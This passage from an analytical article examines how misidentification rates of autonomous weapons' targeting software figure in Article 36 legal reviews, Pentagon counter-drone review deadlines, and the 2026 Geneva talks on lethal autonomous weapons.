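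The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of the total. The army found 5 of the outsiders' 15 cases, or a third. If it found a third of all misidentifications, its ten cases imply about 30 in total, or 6 percent of strikes. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. But both lists probably over-represent strikes in busy places with many witnesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

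Outsiders usually can't tell whether the software, an operator or an old database entry caused an error, and they never see the nominations that operators rejected. They need the army to match their cases with its logs. US Southern Command, which runs the American campaign against boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, told Airwars that it had no infrastructure to deal with the reports Airwars tried to submit, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. An army could also publish the time and place of each strike after a delay, so outsiders could investigate a random sample instead of waiting for someone to report a death.

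## Test evidence in legal reviews of new weapons

Government lawyers have to decide whether a weapon is lawful long before investigators examine a strike. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For a weapon that recognises targets, the answer depends heavily on test results.

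### Who reviews weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons, but lets them decide who carries out the review and what evidence to use. The British Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that its military lawyers advise at several stages of procurement. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required lawyers to review new weapons since 1974. Each service's own lawyers normally do this, and most autonomous weapons also need a policy review by senior officials.

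Joining the Protocol doesn't guarantee that a state reviews its weapons. At arms talks in Geneva in September 2026, Ukraine's delegation said that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures and some members have none, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found in 2017 that only a few states were known to review weapons systematically.

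In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a non-binding guide for reviewers, which recommends examining the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism and consulting technical experts as well as lawyers.

### From a legal question to a measured rate

Reviewers have to ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, because the Protocol forbids attacks with weapons that can't be directed at one. They judge a weapon by its normal expected use, so they have to consider where and how the army plans to use it, but not every way a soldier might misuse it.

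With a rifle, the soldier chooses the target, so the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the bullets land close to where the soldier aims. An autonomous weapon's software helps select the target, so the reviewer also needs to know how well it distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones. The legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue that reviews of such weapons should therefore cover the rules on targeting as well as the traditional rules on weapons.

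A reviewer needs more than the software's error rates to decide whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military objectives, because those rates depend on where it is used. In the earlier example, the same software was right in 99 percent of its nominations on the range and 19 percent in the town. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to judge whether the measured rate is acceptable. To do that, the reviewer needs the following evidence.

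| Evidence | What testers should report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The classes the software may nominate, and the places, seasons and traffic the army expects |
| Misidentification | For each type of non-target and each condition, how many objects the software saw and how many it nominated |
| Uncertainty | The number of independent trials, the confidence intervals and the source of the ground truth |
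| Unfamiliar objects | Results for kinds of object that the developer never had |
| Human procedures | The shares of true and false nominations that operators approve, and the time and information they have |
| Limits on use | Conditions the tests did not cover, and how the army will keep the weapon out of them |

The file should also name the software version tested. Utrecht University's delegation at the Geneva talks, which also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that states test weapons in "representative and anticipated" environments. It warned that looser wording would allow tests in a narrow range of places unlike those where the army will use the weapon. It also wanted states to keep operating logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned, which would let reviewers compare test results with the weapon's performance in service.

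### A drone tested only in the desert

Suppose a state wants to buy a drone that searches for military trucks and attacks them without an operator's approval. In desert tests, it detected 95 percent of the trucks and wrongly selected 3 of 3,000 different civilian vehicles as targets, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.3 percent. The testers have no data from urban areas.

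In a stretch of desert with 5 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, about 99 percent of the drone's nominations would be right, even at the upper end of that interval. The example town has the same number of targets but 2,000 civilian vehicles, and the reviewer has no evidence of how often the drone would misidentify civilian vehicles there. If the rate were the same as in the desert, the drone would nominate two civilian vehicles on average, and 30 percent of its nominations would be wrong. If the rate rose to 1 percent among walls, shadows and unfamiliar lorries, 81 percent would be wrong.

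The state could approve the drone for any use, but it would be guessing how well the drone works in towns. It could approve the drone only for the desert and require a new review before anyone uses it in a town. Or it could postpone the whole decision until the testers have urban data.

A small urban test might be enough to reject the drone. If it nominated 15 of 300 civilian vehicles in a city, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, or about 100 vehicles in the example town. If it nominated none of the 300, the test would be much less useful, because the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 20 vehicles.

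The state could instead allow the drone in towns only if an operator approves each target. The reviewer would then need a test of the drone and its operators together. The state could also refuse the drone altogether, which would be reasonable if the army expected to fight mainly in towns or had no reliable way to keep the drone out of them.

### Approval with conditions

The phrase "some or all circumstances" implies that a weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, so a review can approve it for stated conditions. But the unit that launches the drone may never learn of a condition in a lawyer's memo, and a commander with a thousand drones approved only for desert use will be tempted to use them when fighting moves into a city. The word "desert" is also vague, since deserts contain villages and petrol stations.

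Reviewers can make the condition measurable. They might limit the drone to daylight, ranges below two kilometres and areas with no more than five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and require software that prevents attacks outside a mapped boundary. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Geneva talks, similarly suggested limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks.

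Conditional approval makes sense only if the army can enforce the conditions. If it can't, the reviewer should count the town among the places where the drone is expected to be used and ask for test evidence from urban areas.

### Lawyers and statistics

Few lawyers have training in confidence intervals or sampling, so a supplier could impress them with "99 percent accuracy" from a test that included no civilian vehicles. Engineers could help by explaining the results. Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, a military lawyer, argued in 2012 that the two professions should work together from early on in a weapon's development, so that the tests produce the facts a legal review needs.

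For example, testers might report that the software made no errors on 150 civilian vehicles. A statistician can explain that the true error rate could still be 2 percent, or 40 vehicles in the example town, and a lawyer can judge that figure without knowing the formula. But the engineer who writes the summary could effectively make the legal decision. A second statistician from outside the programme could check the summary, and the lawyer should see the counts for each type of vehicle.

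The two professions also use words differently. At Geneva, Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and Australia wanted weapons to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable. Utrecht's delegation replied that predictability matters in law even though the treaties don't list it as a requirement. A commander who has to take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians must be able to foresee what an attack will do. Measured error rates are therefore relevant to the law, but "sufficiently predictable" doesn't specify how large a test sample must be, such as the number of lorries to photograph.

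### Updates and new theatres

States disagree about when a modified weapon needs another review. The December draft called for one after modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. Some delegations wanted to delete the clause. Ukraine, Spain and Peru wanted to keep it, and Ukraine called it a safeguard because the clause before it covers new weapons. Britain suggested "material" as a term more familiar to legal reviewers, and the chair later said he had adopted it throughout the text because "substantially" was ambiguous, according to another United Nations transcript.

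When a developer retrains a network, nobody can tell from the code whether it now nominates ambulances as targets more often. Testers have to measure the change before lawyers can decide whether it is material.

Armies may object that a full review of every monthly update would keep lawyers permanently busy and could leave known faults in service for longer. To avoid this, lawyers could approve limits in advance on the false-positive rate for each type of civilian vehicle. An update would go ahead if it stayed within all the limits on a secret test set, and would otherwise return to the lawyers. The limits would have to allow for chance, since the number of errors varies slightly between sets of images even when the underlying error rate is unchanged.

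Legal reviews based on test results can't cover software that keeps learning in combat, because the software used in an attack may differ from the version tested. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi argued in a 2021 article on "war algorithms" that legal review should continue as such software develops. The December draft recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. However, a network could learn to treat covered lorries as military trucks without changing its mission parameters. The safest course for a reviewer is to approve only a version that can no longer learn.

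Moving a weapon to a new theatre raises a different problem, because its software may stay the same. The December clause applied to further development and modifications, so sending the desert drone to a city would not have triggered it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is better here because it requires a new policy review when a weapon's surroundings change substantially. The same reasoning supports a new legal review, because the original one judged the weapon by an expected use that has changed.

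### Secret reviews

Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and there are good reasons to keep parts of them secret. For example, an enemy that learned which tarpaulin confuses a drone would start using it. But secrecy also means two states could approve the same drone, one after testing it on 50 civilian vehicles and the other on 50,000, without outsiders finding out.

The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Britain particularly valued this part of the clause because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the final report must not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

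States could publish how many kinds of civilian object they include in their tests, how they establish ground truth and what confidence level they require, while keeping a drone's failures secret. This would allow useful comparisons between states. It would also help smaller states that buy weapons abroad, which have to make their own legal decisions but may have no test range and little evidence besides the seller's figures.

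### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, also speeds up legal reviews. The reviews should generally take no more than 10 days after the lawyers receive the necessary information, according to the Pentagon's press release, as reposted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The Pentagon's components are also to share completed reviews. The release says the memorandum does not authorise violations of the law.

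Ten days may be enough to read a complete file, but not to fill a gap in the tests, such as missing results for the civilian aircraft around a base. The release doesn't define "necessary information". The deadline is reasonable if the term includes tests against those aircraft, but if the supplier's existing file is enough, the lawyer may have to decide without those tests.

Other parts of the memorandum encourage approval. Officials must explain any refusal in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the effort. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule is sound only if officials count a move from a desert base to a city as a different use.

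*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will also collect technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. Lawyers could use these records to find out which aircraft a weapon has never faced. ExecutiveGov reports that passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment will not undergo extensive review. Reviews could therefore miss misidentifications if software in the sensor, rather than in the gun, decides which objects are drones.

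Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line about the deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". According to a footnote, the correction removes references to the deputy, so the 10-day target presumably still stands.

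### What the Geneva talks decided

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Under the December draft, states "should" test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use. It did not specify an error rate, a sample size or any kind of civilian object. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in March that these provisions should become the basis for legal rules.

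In September the experts argued over the word "realistic". Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted it in the text, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain replied that simulations aren't always necessary if other evidence can establish how a weapon will perform. Mexico also accepted an ICRC proposal to mention representativeness, which may matter more for misidentification because a simulated road can look realistic and still contain no civilian lorries.

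The report that the experts adopted early on 5 September is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all references to reliability, predictability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The chair presented the report the following week and said that its measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state would find it hard to meet that requirement without testing the weapon, but it could still claim to have met it on the basis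 of weak tests.

The text still covered legal reviews in the last hours before adoption, when Turkey referred to a paragraph saying that states "must" carry them out. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it understood this to mean only that each state must follow its existing obligations. On that reading, the paragraph does not extend Article 36 to states that are not already bound by it.

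The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote in October. Any party can block an agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. A rule on test evidence would therefore need the consent of the states that removed "reliability" from the September text.
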